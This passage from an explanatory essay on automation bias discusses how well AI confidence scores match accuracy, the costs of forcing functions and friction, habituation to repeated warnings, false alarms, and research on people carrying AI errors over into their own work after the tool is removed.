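for every level of confidence *c* that it states. Of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence, for instance, 90 per cent should be right.

Calibration alone would not show a clerk which contracts to open. In the earlier example, 40 of the 50 errors in 1,000 summaries were in the 100 summaries of amended contracts. If the tool stated 95 per cent confidence in every summary, it would be perfectly calibrated overall but no help in finding the errors. If it stated 60 per cent for amended contracts and 99 per cent for standard forms, it would also be very nearly calibrated, and the clerk could see where to look. Similarly, if a model adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, users can end up rejecting more answers without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

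Measuring an AI system's uncertainty is difficult. Buijsman and colleagues doubt that such measurements can yet show users when to examine an output more critically, partly because tiny changes to an input can make a system badly wrong while its confidence stays high. The figures can also be confusing. In one example from Warren and colleagues, the system correctly labelled a claim about windmills false, with "31% certainty". The researchers had calculated this figure from the entropy of the model's output, which measures how evenly the output was split between the two verdicts. It was not the probability that the verdict was right. If it had been, users should have believed the opposite verdict.

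People respond to such figures. Participants in that experiment used 62.6 per cent of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5 per cent of the low-certainty ones. But the researchers had selected the claims so that the system was right equally often at both levels, which meant that certainty was no guide to accuracy in this experiment. In everyday use, the same response would help people if a system's certainty tracked its accuracy, but would otherwise mislead them.

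If the AI sounded more confident when it was more likely to be right, the deliberating clerk, who accepts whatever sounds confident, would start catching errors without reasoning any better. He would still not know why his standard worked, or that an update might stop it working, unless he or someone else kept comparing confident summaries with the contracts they summarized.

### Annoyance, habit and what remains afterwards

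Forcing functions can annoy people, as the low ratings for the most effective ones suggest. The exercises on AI plans did not significantly raise the overall mental load of the tasks, but one of the 12 people interviewed called the assumptions exercise "more annoying than helpful". Another preferred no exercise because the extra steps interrupted their thinking.

Designers can justify friction more easily where errors are common. Suppose a step takes half a minute and leads a clerk to catch one in five of the errors she would otherwise enter. Each week she handles 225 standard forms, with between two and three errors, and 25 amended contracts, with ten errors. On the standard forms, the step takes about 113 minutes and saves 100. On the amended contracts, it takes about 13 minutes and saves 400. Opening every amended contract would be better still, but if the office wants a forcing step,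 it should add it to the amended contracts.

Some workplaces make it harder to reject a system's output than to accept it. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that if employees must justify at length any departure from a system's recommendation, disagreeing with it becomes burdensome. According to Buijsman and colleagues, doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises can be labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences. A firm that requires a form for every rejected summary but only one click for every accepted one could improve checking just by dropping the form. Accountability can also help, depending on what people are accountable for. Skitka and colleagues found that participants made fewer errors of both omission and commission when accountable for accuracy or overall performance, but not when accountable only for a separate tracking task.

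Responses to prompts can also become habitual. A clerk who has clicked through a thousand warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it, just as the credulous clerk enters summaries. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to repeated security warnings, though varying the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. People are also less likely to disregard a warning timed to interfere less with what they are doing.

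False alarms make the problem worse, especially as tools improve. Suppose a warning appears on 80 per cent of wrong summaries and 5 per cent of right ones. If 50 summaries in 1,000 are wrong, nearly half of the warnings are justified. If a better version of the tool makes ten errors in 1,000, only one warning in seven is justified, although both percentages are unchanged. A clerk who learns from experience will take the warnings less seriously, so the office may need to make them rarer whenever the tool improves.

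Jovchevski and colleagues accept that answering a reflection machine's questions could become a formality. They suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that depend on the substance of what the user has written. They also worry that the user and the machine may adapt to each other over time until the questions are no longer challenging. Reflection machines also take time, so they are unsuitable for decisions that people must make within seconds.

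The remaining objection is that users lose the protection when they move to a tool without prompts, which is why Kubsch prefers to train the habit of checking. The effects of a bad AI system can outlast its use. In the three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people classified images of tissue samples in a simulated medical task, some with help from a fictitious AI that made systematic errors. According to Buijsman and colleagues, those who had used the AI kept making the same kind of errors after the researchers took it away.

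A warning seems to reduce this effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants classified 60 images with an AI's help and then 25 without it. Some had first read a message stressing that the AI could be wrong. The message encouraged them to evaluate the recommendations critically, which made them less likely to repeat the AI's errors, even in the 25 images they classified without it. But participants did not go on to use a different AI system without a warning, so the study does not show whether they would check a new system's answers.
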